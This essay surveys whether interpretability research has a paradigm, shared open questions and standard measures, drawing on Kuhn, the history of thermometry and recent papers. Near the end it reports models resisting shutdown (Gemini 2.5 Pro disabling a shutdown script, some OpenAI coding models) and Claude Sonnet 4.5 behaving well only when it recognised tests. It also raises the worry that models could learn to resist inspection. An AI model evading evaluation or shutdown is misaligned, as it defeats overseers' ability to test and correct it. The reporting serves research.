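# Does interpretability research have shared open questions and standard measures?

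## What would shared questions and standard measures consist of?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. It is needed because developers write a neural network's training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network performs well, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows.

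*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interpretability research to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread the representation of a concept over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier had learned to detect, which was edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Researchers in computer vision and in language processing long worked on related questions separately, and many of them came together under a common name only later. That history is one reason to ask how much the field now has in common.

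### Looking inside a model

When a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a behavioural test records only that the answer is right. It cannot distinguish a model that first identifies the state as Texas from one that has merely stored a link between Dallas and Austin.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each word, the model computes a long list of numbers, its activations, which change with every input. Each layer adds its results to a running total:

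h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations after layer ℓ. The attention component, which moves information between word positions, outputs a_ℓ, and a second component, which transforms the information at each position, outputs m_ℓ. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can ask what each one did.

Input attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the answer, for instance by computing how sensitive the probability of "Austin" is to a small change in the input. The result might be that "Dallas" and "capital" matter a great deal and "the" hardly at all. Because the method mostly doesn't examine the model's internals, how the model gets from Dallas to Austin remains unknown.

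A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. For example, the researcher could collect activations from thousands of sentences about cities, label each with the city's state, train the classifier on them, and test it on cities left out of the training data. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata illustrates the idea with a probe that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from the activations its name produces. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

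Concept-based methods start from ideas that people already have. Some look for the pattern of activations that accompanies a chosen concept, such as "Texas". Barez and colleagues include probes in this group. Other methods build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model, for example, makes its prediction only from concepts that its designers chose in advance.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internal computation and tests claims about it by intervening on it. Its basic unit is the feature. Researchers disagree about the exact definition, but a working one is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text concerns Texas". Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a feature often doesn't correspond to a single neuron. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more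 features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction in activation space, and each α is that direction's strength on the current input. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately while keeping nearly all of the α's at zero. The researcher then labels a direction by reading the texts on which it is strongest. For example, the researcher might label a direction "Texas" if it is strong on texts about Houston, the Alamo and Dallas.

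A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. For the Dallas sentence, a candidate circuit might run from a "Dallas" feature through a "Texas" feature to the components that raise the probability of "Austin".

To test such a candidate, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Ablation replaces a component's activations with a reference value, such as zero or their average over many texts. Suppose the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.8, but only 0.3 after the researcher ablates the supposed Texas feature. The drop is evidence that the feature contributed. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with Chicago in place of Dallas, saves the activations that supposedly carry "Illinois", and inserts them into the Dallas run. If the answer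 switches to "Springfield", that is strong evidence against the idea that the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Steering changes activations to change the model's behaviour. For example, adding a multiple of the Texas direction should push the model towards Texan answers.

Even a clean result of this kind shows only that an intervention changes a behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that this is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind the behaviour, since a direction that steers the model may be only one of several internal structures that matter.

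### Kuhn's stages

Researchers who doubt that all this makes interpretability a settled science often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an accepted example of scientific work, with its laws, applications and instruments, that later researchers take as a model. Sharkey (2025), who rejects the label for mechanistic interpretability in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, defines a paradigm more broadly, as a field's concepts, theories and methods together with its standards for what counts as a legitimate contribution.

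Kuhn's best example of a field before its first paradigm is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group regarded attraction and the production of charge by friction as fundamental and treated repulsion as a side effect. Another started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid. All of them did real experiments, but they had no common ground for deciding which facts mattered, so their fact-gathering was close to random. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff is drawn to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off, because the writers thought the effect looked mechanical. Each writer also had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and responded to rival schools as much as to nature.

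Benjamin Franklin's theory ended most of this. It never quite explained why negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it did better than its competitors, and in Kuhn's account no paradigm explains everything. In the normal science that follows, researchers take the foundations for granted and work on the puzzles that the paradigm supplies, often with instruments that nobody would have built without it. Measurement becomes much more exact. Newton could solve his problems without knowing the value of the gravitational constant, and for a century after his *Principia* nobody devised an apparatus to determine it. After Cavendish did so in the 1790s, physicists kept refining the figure for generations.

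Every paradigm leaves some results unexplained, and scientists can live with these anomalies for decades. A crisis begins when the field's best people cannot resolve an anomaly and it comes to seem more than another puzzle. From about 1890 physicists repeatedly tried and failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which they believed light travelled. Rival versions of ether theory multiplied until Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Kuhn lists such competing versions as a symptom of crisis, along with open discontent, a turn to philosophy and debate over fundamentals.

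A field that has never had a paradigm shows the same symptoms, so a crisis is hard to diagnose. Kuhn's test is that the disagreement in a crisis is smaller and more clearly defined. A crisis can end in one of three ways: the old methods solve the problem after all, the field leaves it for a later generation, or there is a paradigm shift, in which researchers rebuild the field on new fundamentals, with changed methods and goals. Researchers do not give up the old paradigm until they have another to replace it.

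In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn took back part of this scheme. He now thought that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever researcher of success. On this later view, interpretability researchers could share concepts and methods without their field being mature.

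### Four things a field can share

"Does the field have a paradigm?" is too broad a question, so it helps to break it up. A field can share some of these things without the others: open questions, definitions, measured quantities and benchmarks.

An open question is a problem that researchers recognise as unsolved and roughly agree on how to settle. A small example is "Does this model reach Austin by way of Texas?" It is a good question to the extent that people who expect opposite answers would accept the same patching experiment as a test.

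Definitions specify what the words in a question mean. For example, two laboratories might both report a "Texas feature", one meaning a direction from which a probe can read the state, and the other a direction whose removal changes the answer. Their reports may conflict, or seem to agree, without either laboratory noticing that they are about different things.

A measured quantity consists of a number, a procedure for obtaining it and a claim about what the number represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes the reading on an instrument from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object being measured. In the invented ablation above, the fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is a reading, and "the Texas feature accounts for most of the model's confidence" is an outcome. Getting from the reading to the outcome requires assumptions, such as that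 the reference value was neutral and that no other component made up for the loss.

Such assumptions usually come from theory. According to Kuhn, people who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple regularity. Coulomb found his law with an apparatus that measured the force between point charges, which he built because he already supposed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance.

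A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare different people's methods. Someone could assemble a thousand sentences like the Dallas one and score each interpretability method by how often it finds the intermediate state. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the decisions involved in building an AI benchmark include who its intended users are, how to turn the property of interest into tasks, and which metric to score. The Dallas benchmark would also be hard to score because, although Dallas is in Texas, its author doesn't know whether the model computes "Texas" on the way to its answer, so a method that reports no such step could be right.

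Scientists can share measurements without agreeing on what underlies them. Kuhn notes that chemists after Dalton used combining weights and the law of constant proportions as common tools while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. A benchmark might give interpretability researchers a similar common tool, or they might all use its score but interpret it in incompatible ways, depending on the quality of the measurement.

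### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Scientists had to establish both properties for temperature measurements before they had a settled idea of what temperature was.

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). The first remedy was to use fixed points. If all makers mark melting ice as 0 and boiling water as 100, their thermometers agree at those two points, but thermometers filled with different liquids still disagree in between. When a mercury thermometer shows 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol shows 44 and one filled with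 water shows 26.

It was hard to tell which liquid measured temperature correctly. A thermometer shows how much a liquid expands, and inferring temperature from that requires a law connecting the two. To test the law, one would already need to know the temperature. In 1772, De Luc tried to solve this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the mixture's temperature. Where the calculation gave 40.0, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton rejected it because his theory of heat implied otherwise.

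In results published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault set the theories aside and required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers did not meet this requirement. At 350 degrees on an air thermometer, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 degrees, while another made with ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers did meet it, as two instruments filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to roughly 340 degrees.

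Comparability is a test of reliability, so it could rule out a thermometer but could not prove that one that passed showed the true temperature. According to the NYU notes, two types of thermometer might each have passed while disagreeing with the other, and Regnault's test would then have given no way to choose between them. The philosopher Hasok Chang, whose book the notes follow, describes the eventual solution as a series of iterations, which are summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rough idea of hot and cold led to crude instruments, which made the idea more precise, and this in turn allowed better instruments and better tests of theory. People therefore answered "what is temperature?" and "what counts as measuring it?" together.

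AI researchers have recently borrowed the terms "reliability" and "validity" from psychology and the social sciences, where quantities are harder to define than heat. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example that a test of sycophancy should not merely measure politeness. A test that did could return the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. Repeating it would not fix the problem, because averaging many measurements reduces random error but not a bias they all share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats contamination and annotator error as problems with a benchmark's reliability, and says that a reliable benchmark is not in itself the goal.

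Interpretability already struggles with the easier of the two requirements. Researchers often have a language model write a short explanation of each feature, then score the explanation automatically. In simulation scoring, a model uses the explanation to predict how active the feature will be on new text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) tested whether such scores rank features consistently, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none. When only the random draw changed, the coefficient for simulation scoring was negative, meaning the rankings were less consistent than chance. When the text corpus changed, it was 0.028 on one small model. Another method, detection scoring, reached 0.846 on a larger model when a different model wrote the explanations, but it was also unstable across draws and corpora. Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since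 a feature can behave differently in legal text and in fiction.

Evidence for validity is harder to collect. The usual approach, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) takes from work on fairness in computing, is to look at how a measure relates to other things. It should correlate with other measures of the same property and predict outcomes that the property should affect. A score that varies with something irrelevant, such as the length of an explanation, is suspect.

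All of these checks assume some account of the property being measured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova has criticised psychologists who validate happiness questionnaires while avoiding any theory of what happiness is, because the statistics then become a narrow technical exercise. The same could happen to a score for how well an explanation matches a model's computation if its users have not said what counts as a match.

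## Is interpretability a field without a paradigm?

A paradigm in Kuhn's sense includes standards for judging work, so if interpretability had one, its researchers would agree on when an explanation matches a model. Researchers disagree about whether their field has a paradigm. Some say it has none, and others say it has several candidates, none good enough. Sharkey says mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start, inherited from neuroscience.

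### No agreed way to judge the work

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, wrote that Kuhn's account of fields without a paradigm felt "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today". In their view, researchers didn't agree on what they were studying, how to study it, or how to evaluate each other's results.

People were filling the gap with standards from the fields they had trained in. Those from deep learning wanted a benchmark to score interpretability methods, and those from human–computer interaction wanted user studies, in which people try out the explanations. Olah and colleagues worried that the usual standards tested whether a method was useful rather than whether it produced true statements about a network. They suggested borrowing from natural science instead. A researcher would treat a network much as a biologist treats an organism, make empirical claims about it,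 and drop the claims that failed a test.

One obstacle is that it's very hard to say anything reliably true about the behaviour of a whole network. Olah and colleagues therefore studied small circuits, often with fewer than a dozen features. Anyone who understands a circuit of that size should be able to predict what will change when somebody edits its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A wrong account will lead to wrong predictions. But researchers can learn little about what the model does overall from a true claim about one small circuit, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that claims about behaviour could eventually be broken down into claims about circuits.

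The main demonstration in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concerned neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seem to detect curves. The researchers generated images to activate such a neuron as strongly as possible, and these contained curves. Photographs that activated it strongly also contained curves, at the expected angle. When the researchers rotated the photographs, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle took over. They could also read a procedure for detecting curves from the weights, and when they set the weights by hand to carry out that procedure, the result behaved much like the original. They acknowledged that this evidence didn't rule out the neurons also responding, in rare cases, to something other than curves.

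"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" drew three claims from individual cases, which it called speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that features connect into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. It cited as precedent Theodor Schwann's cell theory of 1839, which also made three claims. Biologists kept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

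Olah and Jermyn wrote in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that interpretability still had no established paradigm. They considered it debatable whether thinking of a model in terms of features makes sense at all. If researchers had come to accept the claims about networks, the field would now have something close to a paradigm.

More recent work gives them some support. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), interpretability lacks clear signals of success, whereas a new method in mainstream machine learning has to show gains on established benchmarks. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, includes a survey whose 34 responses named 40 distinct methods. The 24 mentions of feature attribution methods covered 16 different ones. Surveys in other fields, such as chemistry, might well produce long lists too.

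 The stronger evidence in *Position* is its finding that researchers have no consensus on what an explanation is.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, which is something like the natural-science standard. None of the four meets all three criteria. Attention maps, which show how heavily a model weights each word, meet none. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Five of the twelve verdicts are "maybe", so even people who accept this standard can't always tell whether a method meets it.

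### Candidates that fall short

A field can also have shared ideas that aren't yet good enough to organise it. Daniel Tan gave three such ideas scores out of five before announcing a change of direction in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024). Tan's criteria, distilled from Kuhn, were how well the evidence supports an idea, how many different cases it covers, and how easily other researchers can build on it.

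| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework for transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (Anthropic, 2021) rewrites a transformer's computation as a sum of many separate paths. It also splits each attention head into two parts, one that determines which positions the head draws on and one that determines what information it carries over. Both decompositions follow algebraically from the transformer's design, so they hold for every transformer. The framework lost half a point for gaps, including a mistaken account of what one-layer transformers compute.

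Tan complained that the framework works at too low a level. Using it is like trying to tell whether an organism has goals from a complete description of its chemistry.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Researchers have found directions for truth and sentiment, and for the state of the board in a model trained on Othello. But the theoretical argument is loose, because networks also contain nonlinear steps, and some features have a different shape, such as the circle in which models represent the days of the week. Definitions of "feature" also tend to refer back to whatever the model represents, which makes them circular. Tan's most serious objection is that the hypothesis predicts little in advance. When a researcher looks for a direction and doesn't find one, the hypothesis may be wrong or the dataset may be poor.

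The superposition hypothesis scored better. It assumes that few features occur together, so a network can let them overlap. The main evidence is that single neurons respond to unrelated things in every kind of model, but superposition is only one possible explanation. The same thing could happen in a network with no more features than dimensions if the features didn't line up with individual neurons.

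Readable sparse autoencoder features don't settle the question either, because a sparse autoencoder might only be sorting data into clusters. In a toy world where animals differ in leg length and tail length, it might find one feature for each species and miss both underlying variables.

Tan's reasons are more useful than the scores, which don't determine the verdict. The framework gets 14.5 out of 15 and still isn't what Tan wants, so the verdict must depend on whether an idea helps with the questions people care about, which isn't one of the three criteria. Superposition's high marks for generality and open-endedness also depend on it being true.

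### A paradigm inherited from neuroscience

In Sharkey's view, mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of cognition through networks of simple units. Those fields supplied the ideas that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons and overlap with others. When interpretability researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, they are doing roughly what Hubel and Wiesel did with biological neurons in 1959. Ablation resembles experiments in which neuroscientists cool or burn part of a brain. The prized discoveries are also similar. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

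*Zoom In* gives this view some support. Olah and colleagues said that interpretability had no shared way of evaluating work, but they described several of their tests of curve detectors as classic methods from visual neuroscience and thought their evidence met that field's standards.

Sharkey sees two "waves", or smaller paradigms, within the inherited paradigm. The first ran from about 2012 to 2021. Parts of the deep learning community then doubted that networks had any interesting internal structure, so finding and documenting it was a contribution in itself.

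Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were the anomaly that ended this wave. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits very hard to read, because when two neurons with five meanings each are connected, there are 25 possible pairs of meanings to consider.

Sharkey finds it curious that this caused a crisis, since neuroscientists had observed the same thing, which they called "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998. They also already had the method that interpretability researchers eventually adopted, sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders and goes back to work on vision in the 1990s. Several groups turned to it after Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* revived interest in the problem in 2022. The second wave began as attention moved from single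 neurons to directions in activation space.

It has since accumulated anomalies of its own. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, and the entries in large ones aren't basic units. A "Texas" feature in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, or may fail to activate on texts about Houston because a "Houston" feature activates instead. The theory doesn't explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are, or what it means for one representation to span several layers. Results on practical tasks have been mixed. Sharkey thinks a disappointing result in 2025 tipped the field into crisis, although some researchers remain confident in the approach.

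Sharkey's tentative hope for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Adam Shai replied that this sounded much like the second wave. Shai rewrote one of Sharkey's paragraphs with "activation" in place of "parameter", and it read almost as well. Sharkey answered that the method was designed to fix the second wave's anomalies, so it would naturally resemble that wave, and that it had never been presented as a new paradigm.

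Other readers of Sharkey's post questioned its account of the field's history. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that the supposedly neuroscientific ideas date from decades when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and that nearly every science varies something to see what happens. Computational neuroscience may be the best candidate for interpretability's parent field if machine learning is excluded, but this reader thought that a low bar. Another asked why the account left out explainable AI, which had a large literature on the same problems.

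Sharkey had already conceded part of this. Sharkey says that whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to neuroscience or to machine learning is a subjective choice. As part of machine learning, it could "very validly" count as pre-paradigmatic, because its researchers have had to fight for recognition there and are still establishing an agreed set of facts and practices.

### Two communities with the same methods

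Early research on electricity was divided into rival schools. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe something similar in research on language models.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016, and from 2018 they had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP. The mechanistic community began in computer vision. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a classification and were drawing growing criticism at the time. When this group turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers already had much the same goals and methods.

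The two groups had little contact at first. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were reinventing known tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, including better baselines. The newcomers were also repeating old debates, such as whether finding information in a model's activations shows that the model uses it.

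By then "mechanistic" had acquired four meanings. It could refer to explanations in terms of causal mechanisms, any study of a model's internals, the work of one community, or interpretability in general. A popular guide by the researcher Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper it credited for the technique. According to the forum post *what did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, the word has since widened further to cover any use of a model's internals to explain or predict behaviour, and people now call the original project of reverse-engineering a network "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability.

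Relations between NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers have improved. Saphra and Wiegreffe found NLP researchers adopting the "mechanistic" label and speaking at mechanistic workshops, though the two groups still preferred different venues. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write in *Unboxing the Black Box* that the clash started a productive dialogue.

The division between the NLP and mechanistic communities is weaker evidence for the pre-paradigmatic view than it seems. The schools of electrical research that Kuhn described disagreed about which effects were fundamental. The two interpretability communities, by contrast, arrived at similar methods while barely reading each other's work, which suggests that they shared many assumptions but lacked a shared literature. They could avoid much of the wasted effort by reading more of each other's papers.

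### What is verbal and what is factual

Much of the dispute is about words. The choice of parent field is one example, as Sharkey's concession shows. Another is whether "pre-paradigmatic" means having no paradigm or having no good one. Shai suspected that most people who use the term mean the latter. TsviBT, another commenter, asked what else to call a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter. When someone suggested just saying that the field lacks good paradigms, TsviBT objected that having a single word for this category makes it easier to discuss how to work in such fields. Sharkey isn't satisfied with the present paradigm either, so his disagreement with TsviBT on this point is about the term.

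The participants are also describing different things. Sharkey's claim is about mechanistic interpretability, while Olah and colleagues wrote about interpretability as a whole, which has a much larger academic literature. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search of one database for 2024 found 960 publications on interpretable machine learning and 23 on mechanistic interpretability, though it would have missed the many results that appeared only on blogs.

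*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues instead that the wider field has two paradigms. Some researchers design models to be understandable, believing that such models can perform as well as any other. Others explain models that have already been trained, because they expect models built without that constraint to be more widely applicable. Kuhn's 1969 postscript allows for rival paradigms like these.

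Some of the disagreement is factual. Most of Sharkey's anomalies are narrow enough to pass Kuhn's test for a crisis. Feature splitting, for instance, is a problem only for someone who already expects a sparse dictionary to contain a network's real units. The lack of a definition of "feature" passes less easily, because it concerns the field's basic object of study and was already a problem in 2020. "Crisis" seems a fair description of research on sparse dictionaries, but "pre-paradigmatic" still fits interpretability as a whole somewhat better.

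Shai and Sharkey also disagree about how far current ideas are from the right framework. Shai takes the modest progress so far as weak evidence that the neuroscientific approach is wrong, given how easy it is to run experiments on artificial networks. Sharkey thinks the next advance is at least as likely to come from ideas close to current ones as from more distant ones.

These differences affect what researchers should do next, although Sharkey doubts that the label itself does. Sharkey once thought that interpretability researchers should know more neuroscience, but now believes that this would have saved them only a modest amount of time. But Sharkey's account lists problems to work on, and researchers can judge a new method by how many of them it solves.

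Tan's scorecard suggests testing the candidates against rivals, for example by checking whether ordinary clustering does as well as a sparse autoencoder. It also suggests finding applications that would justify even an incomplete theory. Tan eventually left for more empirical work because he was interested in high-level questions, such as what a model's goals and beliefs are.

Because the field lacks a paradigm, Olah and Jermyn advise researchers to spend more time looking at features and other raw observations, and to be wary of summary statistics. In one of their own projects, on a modified way of training sparse dictionaries, the statistics looked promising but proved misleading when they inspected the features. Comparing two hypotheses with a single number works when one of them is probably right. But a physicist in the 1800s who tested explanations of the sun's energy would have left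 out nuclear physics, so the right explanation would not have been among those tested, however precise the measurements.

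## Do researchers agree on the open questions?

Researchers can agree on their field's problems without sharing a paradigm. In Kuhn's account, this agreement comes first, because a paradigm wins support by doing better than its rivals on a few problems that researchers already consider acute. Interpretability researchers have published several lists of problems, which can be compared to see how far they agree.

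### Four lists

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed ten challenges. Most concern building models that people can understand from the start, such as small decision trees, or scoring systems simple enough to memorise. The designer trains such a model by minimising a sum:

average error + C × interpretability penalty

The number C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up for a more understandable model, though Rudin and colleagues see no evidence that a trade-off is generally necessary. The penalty depends on the subject. For a table of medical records, it might count the variables the model uses, but an image classifier is no easier to understand because it uses only a few pixels. Rudin and colleagues therefore thought it futile to try to list every interpretability metric.

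Rudin and colleagues also warned against explaining a finished "black box" instead of replacing it. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model in which race was an important variable. In their view, ProPublica then wrongly assumed that race must be important to COMPAS too.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is a review by 29 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. They start from the networks that developers actually train, and sort the open problems into methods, applications, and the field's social and political setting. The central methods problem is how to split a network into components, describe what each one does, and check the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues also acknowledge an "absence of paradigmatic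 clarity" about the field's goals and how to grade success, although Sharkey argues elsewhere that the field has a paradigm.

Martian, an interpretability company, is offering $1 million for progress on four questions: how to make methods generalisable, useful, complete and scalable. Martian cites a well-known circuit in GPT-2, a small language model, as an example of an incomplete explanation. The circuit explains how the model picks the right name in sentences built from a template, but not how it resolves pronouns in realistic text. The prize focuses on models that write code, because researchers can run a program and inspect each step.

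The last list is the seven open problems near the end of the survey by Barez and colleagues. In the table below, "yes" means a question is one of the listed problems, "in part" means it comes up under another heading, and a dash means the list gives it little or no attention as an open question.

| Question | Rudin and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues | Martian | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
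| What units should researchers use to describe a network? | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| How can they tell that an explanation is correct? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does an explanation hold for other inputs and models? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the methods cope with the largest models? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much of the model is still unexplained? | – | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Do the methods help with safety or engineering? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
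| Can regulators use the results? | – | Yes | In part | – |
| How can developers build understandable models from the start? | Yes | In part | – | – |
| Is mechanistic understanding necessary at all? | – | – | – | Yes |
| Will models learn to resist inspection? | – | – | – | Yes |

The three recent lists have a lot in common, but of the questions they share, only the choice of units also clearly appears in the 2021 list. Even that problem has changed, because Rudin and colleagues wanted to train networks so that each concept has its own place, whereas researchers now mostly try to find the concepts in networks not trained that way.

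Sparse autoencoders and similar tools also raise the COMPAS problem, because they are simplified stand-ins for the model under study. According to Barez and colleagues, how to tell whether a stand-in has learned the same mechanisms as the original is an open problem. A researcher might find no "deception circuit" in the stand-in even though the original has one.

Some questions are broader on one list than on another. Martian wants explanations that still hold when the inputs, model size or architecture changes. Barez and colleagues explain why changes in architecture are a problem. Many current models contain "mixture-of-experts" layers, which send each input to a few of many small subnetworks. If a researcher patches an activation before such a layer, the model may choose different subnetworks further on. The researcher then can't easily tell whether the patched information or the new route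 changed the output.

Only Barez and colleagues ask whether mechanistic understanding is necessary if other methods can guarantee that a system is safe. They think it will remain indispensable in the near term but report no agreement about the longer term. They also worry that capable models could learn to encode information in forms that are hard to analyze, so that better tools would lead to more opaque models.

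The agreement among the recent lists is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because the same people helped write them. Barez and five co-authors list Martian as an affiliation. Mor Geva co-wrote both reviews and gave feedback on the prize call. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, co-wrote the 2025 review. He and Leo Gao of OpenAI also gave feedback on the call. But Nanda and Gao disagree about what the field should try to do, so the shared contributors include people on both sides of its main dispute.

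### The turn to pragmatic work

Nanda's team used to aim at complete reverse-engineering, which means recovering everything a network computes in a form people can follow. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team now chooses problems that bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well for humanity. Because the team can't study future systems, it measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are problems in today's models that stand in for those in future systems. Researchers may use any method that works, including simply reading a model's written reasoning.

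One reason was disappointment with existing techniques. Sparse autoencoders leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher ablates one component, others often compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with models that reason at length and use tools over many steps. Another reason was time, because the team wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility of AGI in two to five. A third was that current models do things earlier ones didn't, such as noticing when someone is testing them.

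The team's account of its own mistakes is the most persuasive part of the argument. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. The team learned much more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It still considers sparse autoencoders useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for.

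Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites Anthropic's work before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of good research. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it recognised the tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a full account of how the model recognised tests. The result isn't conclusive, since the direction might also have contained something that causes misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts this.

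Researchers sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without looking inside it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and Gemini then always complied. A different group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

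Researchers may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such statements but miss a model that deceives strategically. Google DeepMind advises researchers to keep checking whether success on the task would change their minds about the larger problem. This is sensible advice, but it relies on the researchers' judgement, which the proxy task was meant to replace.

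### The case for full understanding

Gao (2025) replied within days, in a personal capacity, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print messages. Each message gives a little information, but the overall picture can mislead, and opening a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to foresee when it will stop working than one who has only seen it succeed.

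Gao argues that ambitious work does have sources of feedback. Researchers could replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations, and check whether the model performs as well as before. They could also remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour persists. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and hope to move to stricter ones. They have less incentive to make that move, because results on a stricter test will probably look no more impressive than older ones.

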